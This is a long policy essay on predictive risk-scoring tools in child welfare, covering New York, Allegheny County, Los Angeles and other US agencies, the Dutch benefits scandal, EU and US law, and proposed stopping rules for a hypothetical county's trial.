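The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* gives the fullest account, based on an internal technical audit that the outlet obtained through a public records request. The model used 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in severe harm to a child. The variables included earlier injuries that caseworkers had found, but also the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the number and ages of the siblings, the caregivers' physical and mental health, and the length in minutes of calls about the child. A critical 2026 article in Defector also lists a rating of the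 family's "financial resource management" and whether the parent was abused as a child.

The auditors wrote that the model's training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases", because the agency investigates some families at disproportionate rates. The model left out race but used variables such as geography that could partly stand in for it. The auditors also warned that, because severe harm is rare, the model's predictions about the hundreds of flagged cases "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". They still concluded that it identified past cases of harm more accurately than the agency's earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one or a caregiver had misused drugs.

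ACS did not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the model flagged a case. Several lawyers and advocates who deal with the agency learned from The Markup that the model existed. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing in the documents her office receives in these cases suggests that such tools are used.

### The agency's defense

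ACS mainly argues that the model only sets priorities and that staff make every decision about a family. NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) gives the team's capacity as about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, or 6 percent. ACS therefore needs some way to choose cases, and its older criteria were crude too. The report also states that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, so they can't defer to them.

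The reviewers know that the model selected their cases. A review can change what happens to a family, even though the city's report says that the tool doesn't support decisions about services or interventions beyond the choice of cases for review. Marisa Kaufman, an ACS spokesperson, told The Markup that reviewers may direct investigators to interview relatives and other contacts, refer the family to services, or consult the agency's family court lawyers. A parent may experience these steps as a sudden increase in suspicion and never learn the cause.

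Kaufman acknowledged that no predictive tool is free of bias. She said ACS uses current as well as past data and audits whether the model performs similarly for all racial groups. The agency has not studied how the extra review affects removals or other outcomes, and she said an experiment wasn't feasible. ACS may not need one, because the team's limited capacity creates a cut-off. The agency could compare families just above it with families just below it, who differ little except in whether they get the review.

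ACS has since retrained the model on closed investigations from 2012 to 2022 and extended it to families on a less adversarial track called CARES. "Severe harm" now means a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse within 24 months. The city's report says the inputs come only from ACS's administrative data, including past investigations and time in foster care, but doesn't list them. They could still include neighborhood and mental health, since caseworkers record both. The report also says the case number is now the only identifier in the data. That is enough to trace a flag to a family, so ACS could notify flagged families.

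### Six tools and a disclosure law

The report lists six ACS tools, each with a different consequence for families.

| Tool | First used | What it predicts | What ACS uses it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated Safety Analysis Protocol | May 2018 | Substantiated physical or sexual abuse within 24 months | Choosing investigations for review |
| Prevention Score Card | September 2021 | Another substantiated case within 24 months of starting services | Comparing service providers whose families have similar risks |
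| Housing Prioritization | April 2023 | An application for, and eligibility for, homeless shelter within 12 months | Helping to allocate 100 housing vouchers |
| Caseloads Projection | July 2024 | The number of open investigations in each borough | Assigning staff |
| Service Utilization Model | January 2025 | Another substantiated case within 24 months of the end of services | Finding low-risk families who have stayed in services a long time |
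| Family Team Conference Model | February 2025 | A substantiated case within 24 months, scored about 100 days into services | Sending specialists to planning meetings |

The case for individual notice varies with the tool. A staffing forecast doesn't score individual families, so there is nobody to notify. But a family that doesn't get a housing voucher has good reason to ask whether the model missed it, and would probably welcome a higher score.

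The public knows about these tools because New York City Council's *Local Law 35* (2022) requires city agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. According to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws, agencies must give each tool's name, purpose, data, vendor and starting date, but may not disclose anything that would endanger safety or interfere with an investigation. ACS had already relied on a similar exemption in state law. Abdurahman describes a December 2019 request for records on the agency's predictive analytics. After nine months, ACS released three heavily redacted documents and refused to release the algorithm because, it said, disclosure "could endanger the life or safety of any person".

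A parent cannot learn from the annual report whether a model scored her child. The report also depends on what agencies choose to report. In an August 2026 follow-up to a 2023 audit, the state comptroller found that the city still had no complete inventory of AI tools and no formal process for public concerns, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026). Smart Cities Dive reports that the city also had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias.

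A newer law could fill part of the gap. The council voted 48 to 0 in November 2025 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office would assess the risks of tools before agencies deploy them, receive complaints and take corrective action, according to intro.nyc's summary of the bill, *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). It was due to be set up by June 2026. City Hall said in July that the budget included six positions for the office, but had announced nothing further by late August. Even a fully staffed office would rely on complaints from people who mostly don't know that a model has scored them.

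### What parents say about consent

*Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System* (Washington, 2025) draws on interviews with 13 Black parents in New York. Only two had heard of the agency's algorithms, and none knew that information about their own families was used to calculate a score. The paper focuses on the model that predicts repeat maltreatment in preventive services, which uses more than 260 data points. At least 70 come from an assessment that caseworkers fill in, and at least 21 record enrollment in therapy-focused programs.

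One mother, whom Washington calls Kassy, went to a police station three months after giving birth to report that her child's father had assaulted her. An officer reported her to the child abuse hotline. ACS workers came to her door that night and told her to undress the baby so they could inspect him. On a later visit, she signed a form that gave the agency access to her son's medical records. "I didn't really look closely into it," she said, because she wanted the workers out of her life. The agency found no maltreatment but still referred her to preventive services. She asked the program for copies of what she had signed but never received them.

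Another mother, Kaye, withdrew her consent, but her health provider kept sharing information. A third, Emiras, refused to sign while her children were temporarily in foster care, and said workers then lied to the judge and stopped her visits. Parents who sign under this kind of pressure, without being told about the prediction, haven't meaningfully agreed to it.

*Calculated Risks* (Washington, 2026) presents parents' accounts without the agency's side, and these are better evidence of how ACS collects data than of what the scores did. It reports that parents "felt" algorithmic judgment in the services workers required of them, but a parent who can't see a score can't distinguish its influence from a caseworker's suspicion. Several parents also said that a flag had raised their priority for public housing, so some families may benefit from being flagged. The study's two write-ups give different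 counts, 36 interviews with 13 parents and 39 with 12. Each parent gave three interviews, so the totals have probably been switched.

Other parents worry more that their records are permanent. Jasmine Mitchell, a student and singer, told The Markup that ACS had investigated her in 2021 and again a year later, and that both reports proved unfounded. "I'm still in the database," she said. To help her, the agency would have to stop counting unfounded investigations, because it did investigate her twice and correcting errors would not change that.

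### The Associated Press and Allegheny County

The Associated Press drew national attention to these issues with its reporting on Allegheny County, which began in April 2022. It reported the racial gap in "mandatory" labels and obtained an unpublished analysis in which the tool's developers had found "no statistically significant effect" on the disparity in investigations. The later study by Rittenhouse and colleagues did find a narrower gap. The county disputed parts of the coverage, and its web page on the tool links to a response in which the Carnegie Mellon researchers corrected the AP's account of their work.

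Reporters Ho and Burke (2023), in *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare*, found that the tool had at times used diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders, as well as records of Supplemental Security Income, a federal payment to people with disabilities. The county answered that such data help predict removal, and that parents with disabilities "may also have a need for additional supports and services". It added that it had sometimes removed disability-related inputs when it updated the tool.

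Youth Today's *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities* carries the AP's account of Andrew and Lauren Hackney. Andrew has a comprehension disorder and nerve damage from a stroke, and Lauren has an attention disorder that affects her memory. In 2021, during a shortage of baby formula, their daughter began refusing her bottles. A doctor sent them to the emergency room, where staff found her dehydrated and malnourished. She recovered, but child welfare officials took her into foster care. When a social worker asked Andrew how often he fed the baby, he said twice a day, meaning his own share. Doctors later diagnosed the girl with a disorder that can disrupt the sense of taste.

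In ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*, the Hackneys' lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told the parents, "The machine has labeled you as high-risk." The county says caseworkers outside the hotline don't know the scores. Frank also recalls hearing a social worker discuss a mother's score in court around 2018, but county officials said they couldn't imagine that happening. The Hackneys can't check whether the tool labeled them high-risk, because the county won't disclose whether their daughter had a score or what it was. A hospital's report of a malnourished infant might well have led to an investigation and removal anyway. Their case is therefore poor evidence that the tool separated the family, and the county's secrecy appears to prevent anyone from finding out whether it did.

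Two people told the AP that civil rights lawyers at the Justice Department had urged them in the fall of 2022 to file formal complaints, and Frank filed one for the Hackneys that October. She says the department officially opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and the county said in January 2023 that it had not heard from the department. At the end of 2023, the Hackneys were still waiting for their daughter's return. No finding, settlement or lawsuit from the inquiry is publicly known.

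### Disability and civil-rights law in the United States

The Americans with Disabilities Act bars state and local agencies from discriminating on the basis of disability. It covers many mental illnesses and recovery from addiction, though not current illegal drug use. Its regulations forbid eligibility criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities, unless the criteria are necessary. Any safety requirements must be based on actual risks, not speculation or stereotypes. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act places similar duties on agencies that receive federal money, and a 2024 federal rule under it specifically covers child welfare.

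Robyn Powell, a law professor quoted in the ABA Journal, argues that this rules out disability-related inputs. Emily Putnam-Hornstein, one of the Allegheny tool's developers, replies that every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, on paper or on a computer, includes parents' mental health and substance use. Her point matters because banning such inputs only in software would leave caseworkers free to weigh the same facts less consistently.

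Much would depend on whether the inputs are necessary and what they predict. Agencies have long removed children from parents with disabilities at high rates, so a diagnosis could help predict removal even if it were a poor predictor of danger. Traci LaLiberte, who studies disability and child welfare, says there is no evidence that these parents harm their children more often than other parents do. The auditors of Allegheny's tool found that it was about as accurate without behavioral health data, so it would be hard to argue that those data are necessary. A court might still ask whether an investigation is the kind of public service that the rules on eligibility criteria cover.

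The law gives parents more protection when an official judges an individual parent by a label. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Arizona's child welfare agency discriminated against parents with disabilities. In one case the department said the agency's concerns rested on "stereotypes and speculation, not specific things the mother did". A family can use this reasoning against a score only if it can show that the score affected the decision, and it needs to know the score to do that.

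Families who claim racial discrimination face a further barrier. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act forbids such discrimination by agencies that receive federal funds, but since 2001 private plaintiffs have had to prove that it was intentional, which is difficult when a model leaves race out. Federal agencies could act against unequal effects without proof of intent, but an April 2025 executive order directed them to give such cases low priority.

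Families can also argue that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitles them to see the score. Courts weigh what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it, and the burden on the government. Parents have a strong interest in keeping their children, so this test favors disclosure if a score contributes to a removal. If the score led only to an investigation, the agency can argue that it has not yet taken anything from the family.

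### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, families who couldn't see or contest the government's suspicions lost their savings, and many lost their homes. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to score applications, and officials checked those with the highest scores by hand. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and low income also made selection more likely. Amnesty International, which investigated the model in 2021, found that the officials had to look for problems without any explanation of why an application had scored high.

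The model selected only some of the victims. The authority also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, because it assumed that most were committing fraud. The rules were so rigid that if a parent had received 10,000 euros and couldn't prove she had paid the last 500 of her own share of the costs, the authority could reclaim all 10,000. It also refused many parents a payment plan after labeling them as fraudulent or grossly negligent, often on weak evidence.

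Parents had a formal right to appeal, but it did them little good. They often didn't know which document was missing, and some who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out. Until October 2019, the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing approach because it believed the law left no room for a fairer result.

The Dutch national ombudsman criticized the tax authority's treatment of one group of parents in 2017. In 2020 the data protection authority found that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined it 2.75 million euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the government had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and also blamed parliament and the courts. The cabinet resigned the next month. In 2022 the government acknowledged institutional racism in the tax authority.

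Early estimates put the number of affected parents at about 26,000. By 2025 nearly 70,000 had applied for compensation, and the government had recognized roughly 40,000 as victims. Each recognized victim receives at least 30,000 euros and relief from many debts. Parents with larger losses must have a further assessment, which many were still awaiting more than four years after the cabinet fell.

Statistics Netherlands found that authorities placed more than 1,600 children of parents affected by the scandal outside the home between 2015 and 2021. Its later analysis found no sign that the scandal had made such measures more likely, since these families had already had more contact with child protection. That analysis concerns averages, so it can't rule out that debt contributed to some of the placements.

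### European law and child protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives families more rights than most Americans have. People can see the data an agency holds about them and have errors corrected. They also have a qualified right not to face a significant decision made solely by automated means. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, a hotline score might qualify if staff almost always followed it, but probably not if they often disregarded it. In 2025 the court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system used their data. National laws can restrict access to protect a child or another person.

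The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has banned some forms of social scoring since February 2, 2025. The European Commission's guidelines on the ban give the example of a child-protection agency that scores families using information from unrelated parts of their lives and removes children over minor matters such as missed medical appointments. The ban does not cover a tool that uses relevant records for a legitimate purpose and leads to a proportionate response.

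The Act also lists "high-risk" uses. Public bodies that adopt one must assess its effect on fundamental rights, assign competent people to oversee the system, and tell those affected that they are using it. Anyone significantly affected by the resulting decision can demand an explanation of the system's role. These duties were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU's institutions agreed in 2026 to postpone them to December 2, 2027. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

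Child protection isn't named on the list. The closest entry covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The Dutch benefits model would clearly have fallen under it, and a tool that allocates housing vouchers or family support probably would too. A score that helps decide whether to investigate a parent fits much less well, because an investigation isn't a benefit that families apply for. Unless regulators or courts read the entry broadly, European families could have a stronger right to an explanation when an agency uses a model to deny them help than when it uses one to decide whether to investigate them.

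## Deciding whether to build, change or stop a tool

An agency that wants better hotline decisions can leave them to its staff, use a manual scale, give screeners a model's score, or use a model only to offer services and spare low-risk families an investigation. The best choice depends on what the agency finds in its own cases.

| Option | Findings that favor it | Findings against it |
|---|---|---|
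| No tool | Workers who read the same file mostly agree, and the referrals they close rarely end in serious injury | Decisions depend heavily on who is on duty |
| Manual scale | It ranks local families about as well as a model does | Staff fill it in after they have decided |
| Model for screening | In a trial, children's injuries fall and racial gaps at equal risk don't grow | The gains appear only in the agency's own records |
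| Model for services or diversion | Many investigations of low-scoring families find nothing, or the agency has help that families want | Low scores often mean that the agency has few records on the family |

### A manual scale that staff often ignored

Los Angeles County reviewed its manual scale after the 2016 death of Yonatan A., an 11-year-old whose family its child-welfare agency had investigated four times. Each time, the Structured Decision Making scale had rated the family a high risk for another referral, but the investigation ended without a substantiated allegation. *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (Nash, 2017) cites a California study in which the scale's developers followed families for 18 months.

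| Risk level on the scale | Investigated again | Maltreatment substantiated | Child removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.9% | 5.2% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | 31.3% | 11.3% | 4.4% |
| High | 43.3% | 17.8% | 8.8% |
| Very high | 49.4% | 22.9% | 13.4% |

The scale ranked the four groups correctly on all three outcomes, though those outcomes all come from agency records. Several caseworkers told the county that they mostly used the scale to document decisions they had already made.

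Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, also describes an analysis of referrals that ended in a death, near-fatality or other critical incident. Among children rated high or very high risk, staff had opened a case for 304 of the 471 with a substantiated allegation, but for only 5 of the 167 without one. Every child in this analysis came to harm, so it doesn't measure how often the same practice was safe. But because staff rarely opened a case unless an allegation was substantiated, a more accurate score would probably have changed little. An agency with this problem could change its rule for opening cases and keep the scale.

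### Why Illinois, California and Oregon stopped

The Illinois tool, Rapid Safety Feedback, scored children from 1 to 100 on their risk of death or serious injury. *Illinois Drops Rapid Safety Feedback Predictive Analytics Tool*, in the Chronicle of Social Change, reports the Chicago Tribune's finding that alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. The tool gave 4,100 children a 90 percent or higher probability of death or serious injury. If those probabilities had been accurate, at least 3,690 would have died or been seriously injured. Eckerd Connects, the nonprofit that created the tool, said the scores only measured how closely a child resembled past cases, and regretted its wording.

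The tool also failed to flag several children who died. Any tool will miss some deaths, so these cases alone don't prove it was useless, but the Tribune found many data entry errors in two of them. The software also failed to link investigations of siblings. According to the Associated Press (2017), Illinois ended the $366,000 program and set out to link investigations better. It also considered asking legislators to let it keep records of unproven allegations. Better linking would help caseworkers with or without a model, but keeping unproven allegations would leave more families with a permanent record.

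California ended its state project in 2019. CSDA's *California Child Welfare Predictive Risk Model Proof of Concept*, the developers' account, reports that the model identified children who would have chronic or intensive agency involvement more accurately than the manual scale did. But according to KION, a state spokesman said the state stopped because of findings about racial equity. Counties continued to use the manual scale.

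An ethics review of the California project accepted race as a possible input because it might improve accuracy. NCCPR's *In child welfare, where do ethics reviews come from?* (2022), a post by an advocacy group hostile to these tools, quotes a 2019 state memo that rejected that position. The lead reviewer was Brett Drake, whose research attributes higher reporting rates for Black children to greater need. He has published with Emily Putnam-Hornstein, who led the team that built the model. The state said the project's research grant required the review. Drake's views and connections don't make his review wrong, but an agency that wants an independent review should choose the reviewer itself.

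Oregon gave conflicting reasons for dropping its hotline model in June 2022. The model used only child welfare records and included a "fairness correction" intended to offset racial bias. *Oregon dropping AI tool used to help decide child abuse cases* (Ho and Burke, 2022) reports that the agency told staff the change would reduce disparities in who gets investigated. But Willamette Week's *Oregon Department of Human Services to End Its Use* (2022) reports that a spokesman, Jake Sunderland, denied that racially biased results were the reason. He said the model's score could not be incorporated into its replacement, Structured Decision Making.

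That explanation is weak, because staff can consult two tools without combining them into one formula. Sunderland would not elaborate on any disparities behind the change, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the fairness correction had failed or whether the manual scale would treat families more equally. Oregon had also paused a model for deciding when foster children could go home, because its data were inadequate.

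### Scoring families nobody has reported

The California memo also called it "unethical" to score all families and approach those with no child welfare history, because this would violate their privacy and their right to raise their children as they see fit. Proposals in Denmark and New Zealand failed largely over similar objections.

Gladsaxe, a municipality near Copenhagen, planned to combine public records to find vulnerable children before anyone reported them. Its system gave 3,000 points for a parent's mental illness, 1,000 for a missed doctor's appointment, 500 for unemployment and 300 for a missed dental appointment. The Danish government had proposed letting other municipalities do the same, but shelved the plan around the end of 2018 after critics called it mass surveillance.

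Danish researchers then developed a tool for children who had already been the subject of a report, which avoided the objection to scoring everyone. But in *Failing Our Youngest* (2024), Moreau, Sinatra and Sekara audited the tool and found inconsistent scores, unsuitable proxy outcomes and discrimination by age.

In New Zealand, Vaithianathan and colleagues developed an early model that scored young children in families receiving public benefits. Officials later proposed to score newborns and wait two years to see whether the predictions came true. In 2015 the social development minister, Anne Tolley, stopped the study and wrote on the proposal, "These are children, not lab rats." The government then reorganized the whole service and opened a new children's ministry in 2017.

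Tolley objected more to the test than to prediction itself. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by scoring the past records of older children whose outcomes they already know. But such a test can't show whether high-scoring families would accept an offer of help, or whether offering it would work.

Allegheny County tries to avoid coercion in Hello Baby, a separate program that uses a model to offer support to families with newborns. Parents can opt out, and the county has promised not to use these scores in maltreatment investigations. Offering help is a much better use of an uncertain prediction than starting an investigation, because a family can refuse the help. But the program doesn't resolve California's privacy objection, because the county may process a family's records unless the parents opt out. Asking parents to opt in would resolve it, but the program would probably reach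 fewer families.

### Los Angeles expands its second model

Los Angeles County began testing AURA, a tool for predicting severe abuse, in 2014 and dropped it three years later after it produced thousands of false positives, according to StateScoop's *Won't somebody think of the children*. In August 2021 the county introduced a new model in three regional offices, after 18 months of planning described in Los Angeles County DCFS's *The Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Pilot* (2022).

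The new model scores referrals after the hotline has sent them to investigation. If a referral scores in the top 10 percent and involves a child aged ten or younger, a supervisor watches the investigation more closely. The model uses 292 inputs to predict removal within two years. *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.830 and wrongly interprets it to mean that the model classified 83 percent of test cases correctly. A more useful figure is that 56.9 percent of children in the top 10 percent later entered foster care.

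The main evidence for the program is a 23 percent reduction in deaths and near-deaths after high-risk investigations in the pilot offices, relative to similar investigations elsewhere in the county. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues call the reduction statistically significant but give neither the number of children nor a confidence interval. Deaths and near-deaths are much closer to what the public cares about than a fall in referrals. But the county chose the pilot offices, so other differences between these and the remaining offices could have contributed to the reduction. The benefit may also come from the extra supervision, which the county could have directed instead at families rated very high on the manual scale.

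In September 2024 Los Angeles County announced that it would adopt the tool permanently. The county DCFS's *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* reports that racial disparities did not increase in the pilot offices. Another 16 offices had joined by June 2026, though the last of them had not yet started using the tool. Once every office uses it, the county will have no offices without it for comparison. The county could have chosen the order of expansion at random and compared offices that started early with those still waiting.

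The county also uses the model to reconsider investigations of low-risk families. Since July 2025, staff in three offices have received alerts about referrals that score in the bottom half and meet other conditions, such as having no allegation of physical or sexual abuse. Staff can close the referral, close it and connect the family with services, or continue the investigation. In five months, the tool flagged 378 of 2,005 investigations. All three offices said it sometimes flagged neglect referrals that clearly needed investigation, and that this typically happened because the family had little history in the system.

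The developers conclude that staff are willing to use the tool to revisit hotline decisions, but they don't report how many referrals staff closed or what happened to those children. The county planned to track both for three months from May 2026 and use the findings to decide whether to expand. The published plan doesn't set a level of harm or wasted effort that would end the project.

Low scores need careful interpretation. In a smaller review, county staff reread 40 referrals involving Black children that had low scores and had ended without a substantiated allegation or an open case. They still considered the investigations appropriate, often because the police had reported domestic violence and the families needed follow-up. The model may have missed real needs, or the reviewers may have been reluctant to criticize their own agency's hotline. A fairer test would have mixed in similar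 referrals involving white children and hidden the children's race from the reviewers.

### The 2026 federal grants

The federal government wants more states to try prediction. ACF's *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) offered 6 million dollars for ten three-year projects. StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions* lists the recipients as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Each gets roughly 600,000 dollars. Ohio and Oklahoma had previously dropped the product that failed in Illinois.

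The projects differ in how much they could harm a family. Indiana is building a tool to match foster children with homes, according to Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026). Nebraska plans to combine data from several sources to identify children at risk "before a crisis occurs", according to Nebraska DHHS's *Nebraska Selected for Federal Grant to Advance Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare* (2026). Nebraska will build the tool itself, which should make it easier to inspect than a vendor's product. The state still needs to tell the public whether the tool will score families nobody has reported.

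Every project must have a plan for continuous monitoring. The agency must explain how it will re-examine the model's weights, how it will decide whether its risk thresholds suit local conditions, and when workers can override them. These requirements are useful, but ACF doesn't set an error rate or level of disparity at which a project must stop. It gave evaluation plans at most 10 points when scoring applications, the same as the bonus for joining its foster-home initiative.

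Money for evaluation shouldn't be the main obstacle. If a tool cost as much as the one in the Colorado trial county, a grantee would have around $300,000 left after three years for training, staff and evaluation. States outside the program can also claim federal money for half of certain costs, so other tools may spread without the grants' monitoring conditions.

### Disparity audits under the research ban

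Grantees may not spend the federal money on diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility activities, including research, to the extent the law allows this ban. ACF doesn't define this research, so it is unclear whether grantees can use the money to compare a model's errors between Black and white children. A reasonable reading is that they can, because an agency can't establish that a model works without checking whether it works for all the children it scores. Federal civil-rights law also still applies.

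The application criteria partly support this reading. Applicants get credit for experience with "ethical and equity considerations", and the instructions include a question about reducing bias. But officials also considered compliance with the ban when choosing winners, so applicants had a reason to avoid proposing anything that looked like a racial audit.

A grantee should ask for a written answer early, since federal staff review and approve each project's plans. If the answer is no, the state could pay for the audit with its own money, because the ban as worded covers only the grant. The agency should also save each referral's predicted probability, the provisional and final decisions, the later outcomes, and the child's race and disability status where known. An outside researcher could then calculate the disparities.

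Audits by neighborhood, income or type of reporter can't replace an audit by race, though they may be easier to fund. Screeners could treat Black and white families differently within every income group, and a comparison of rich and poor families would not show it.

### Britain's local approach

Britain has no national predictive tool for children's social care. In England, the Department for Education supports councils' use of AI but lets them choose the tools. Bath argues that the government should pause. The disappointing English pilots of 2020 make a strong case for pausing prediction, but a weaker one for pausing software that only drafts notes.

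Two other policies affect what councils could do. A bill introduced in December 2024 provided for each child to have a single identifier, which would make it easier to link records from schools, health services and social care. Linking records could fix some of the data problems that weaken prediction, but it would also make families easier to monitor. The government's standard for publishing details of algorithmic tools is mandatory for central departments but not for councils, which make the decisions about families.

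### What the tool should be compared with

Officials who support these models mostly compare them with unaided judgment. Erin Dalton, the director in Allegheny County, says in NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle* that workers shouldn't have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year "with incredibly imperfect information". FREOPP (2026), a think tank, titles one part of its case for prediction "The Concerns Are Real and So Is the Cost of Doing Nothing". Both are right that rejecting a model leaves the existing errors in place, but a county can also reduce errors with more staff, a better manual scale or more time per referral. Linda Spears, who heads the Child Welfare League of America, says in Nextgov's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* that prediction is useful but won't fix everything behind poor decisions, especially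 during a workforce crisis.

Reformers accept that data can help but want agencies to use it differently. Some want tools that help workers understand and support a family, like the trauma-informed one in Wisconsin. Others want to use data to examine the agency itself, for example by finding offices that investigate unusually many low-risk families or services that parents can't get. An error in a tool that examines the agency is less likely to put a particular family under suspicion. But a screener can't use that tool to decide what to do about the next call, so the agency might also need a screening method.

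Abolitionists reject the comparison with unaided screeners because they object to the investigations themselves. Dorothy Roberts, in *Torn Apart* (2022), argues for replacing the system with direct support for families. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *DCF(S) Stands for Dividing and Conquering Families* (2023) describes child welfare as "family policing", a network that watches and controls families. Washington acknowledges emerging research suggesting that algorithms have not increased disparities for Black children, but argues that claims of fairness help legitimize a coercive system.

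For someone who holds this view, a lower error rate is not enough to justify a tool. An agency that doesn't accept abolition should still compare a model with other options, including money for rent or child care. The argument is harder to apply when someone calls about a child in immediate danger and a worker has to decide whether to visit that day.

In *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services*, Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues (2019) held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with child welfare, agency employees and service providers. They found that distrust of the existing system was a major reason for discomfort with algorithms. The researchers, several of whom also develop these models, suggested more transparency and better communication. Better communication may help if parents misunderstand a tool, but it won't help much if they understand it and distrust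 the agency for good reason.

Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, asked more directly whether agencies should use these models. In seven workshops, 35 people who had been affected by the system or worked in it worried that the models would continue or worsen existing problems. They suggested other ways to use data to support families, and changes that needed little or no technology. Neither group was a representative sample, so the workshops can't establish what most parents want, but they show that an agency will get different answers if it asks whether to have a tool rather than how to improve one.

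### Stopping rules for an imaginary county

Larch County, an invented example, receives 10,000 referrals a year that its staff are free to screen out. Without using any tool, they choose 4,500 to investigate. An outside analyst applies a manual scale and a model to last year's referrals and compares the results with hospital records.

Among the 5,500 referrals that staff closed, 330 families had a child treated in hospital for an injury within six months. Of these 330 families, 66 were among the 550 the model ranked highest, and 60 were among the 550 the manual scale ranked highest. If an investigation prevents one injury in five, investigating the model's 550 families would prevent about 13 injuries, compared with 12 for the scale's. A difference of about one injury is a weak case for choosing the model over the scale at the hotline.

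The analyst finds a larger opportunity among the investigations. About 1,200 involved low-scoring families with no allegation of physical or sexual abuse and no recent substantiated case, and 95 percent of these ended with no finding and no service. The county decides to test whether staff can safely close some investigations like these after a second review. If the hospital records had shown that the model found far more injured children than the scale did, a trial at the hotline would have made more sense.

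For two years, the county randomly divides eligible families by household. Each year, about 600 go to a review team that can close the referral and offer voluntary help, and 600 go straight to investigation. A family that declines help faces no penalty. The county publishes its stopping rules before the first review, and an outside analyst, not the developer, applies them.

| Check | Trigger | Consequence |
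|---|---|---|
| Death or near-fatality after a closure | Any case | Immediate case review, with power to pause closures |
| Injuries within six months, for each year's families | At least 12 more injured families in the review group | Reviews stop |
| Racial gap in closures, each year | Staff close referrals of Black families at least 10 points less often than those of white families | Reviews pause until the county explains and corrects the gap |
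| Usefulness, after one year | Fewer than 100 closures | The project ends |
| Missing records, each quarter | Decisions or outcomes missing for over 5% of families | Reviews pause until staff complete the records |
| Expiry | 30 months after the start | The tool shuts off unless the county board votes to keep it |

The county chose the injury trigger by calculating how often it would raise a false alarm or miss a real increase. Suppose 5 percent of investigated families, or 30 of 600, have an injured child. If reviews make no difference, chance would still produce a gap of 12 or more, enough to set off the trigger, in about 6 percent of years. If reviews raise the rate to 8 percent, the trigger would detect the increase within a single year about 78 percent of the time. A trigger of 20 would cause fewer false alarms but would miss this increase more than half the time.

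The racial trigger is less sensitive. If 200 of the reviewed families are Black and 400 are white, and staff close about half of all reviewed referrals, chance alone would trigger it in about 1 percent of years, but it would detect a true gap of 10 percentage points only about half the time. The analyst therefore also combines both years of data and checks whether the eligibility conditions exclude Black families more often.

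The county bases its minimum of 100 closures partly on staff time. If a review takes 1.5 staff hours and an investigation takes 20, 600 reviews take 900 hours, and 45 closures would save the same amount of time. The county sets the minimum higher because it also has to pay for the model and the evaluation.

Passing these checks would not prove that the reviews are safe. If both groups have an injury rate of 5 percent after two years, the 95 percent confidence interval would still include an increase of about 1.7 percentage points, or roughly ten more families with an injury for every 600 reviewed. The board should decide before the trial whether it would accept that uncertainty in return for perhaps 300 fewer investigations a year.
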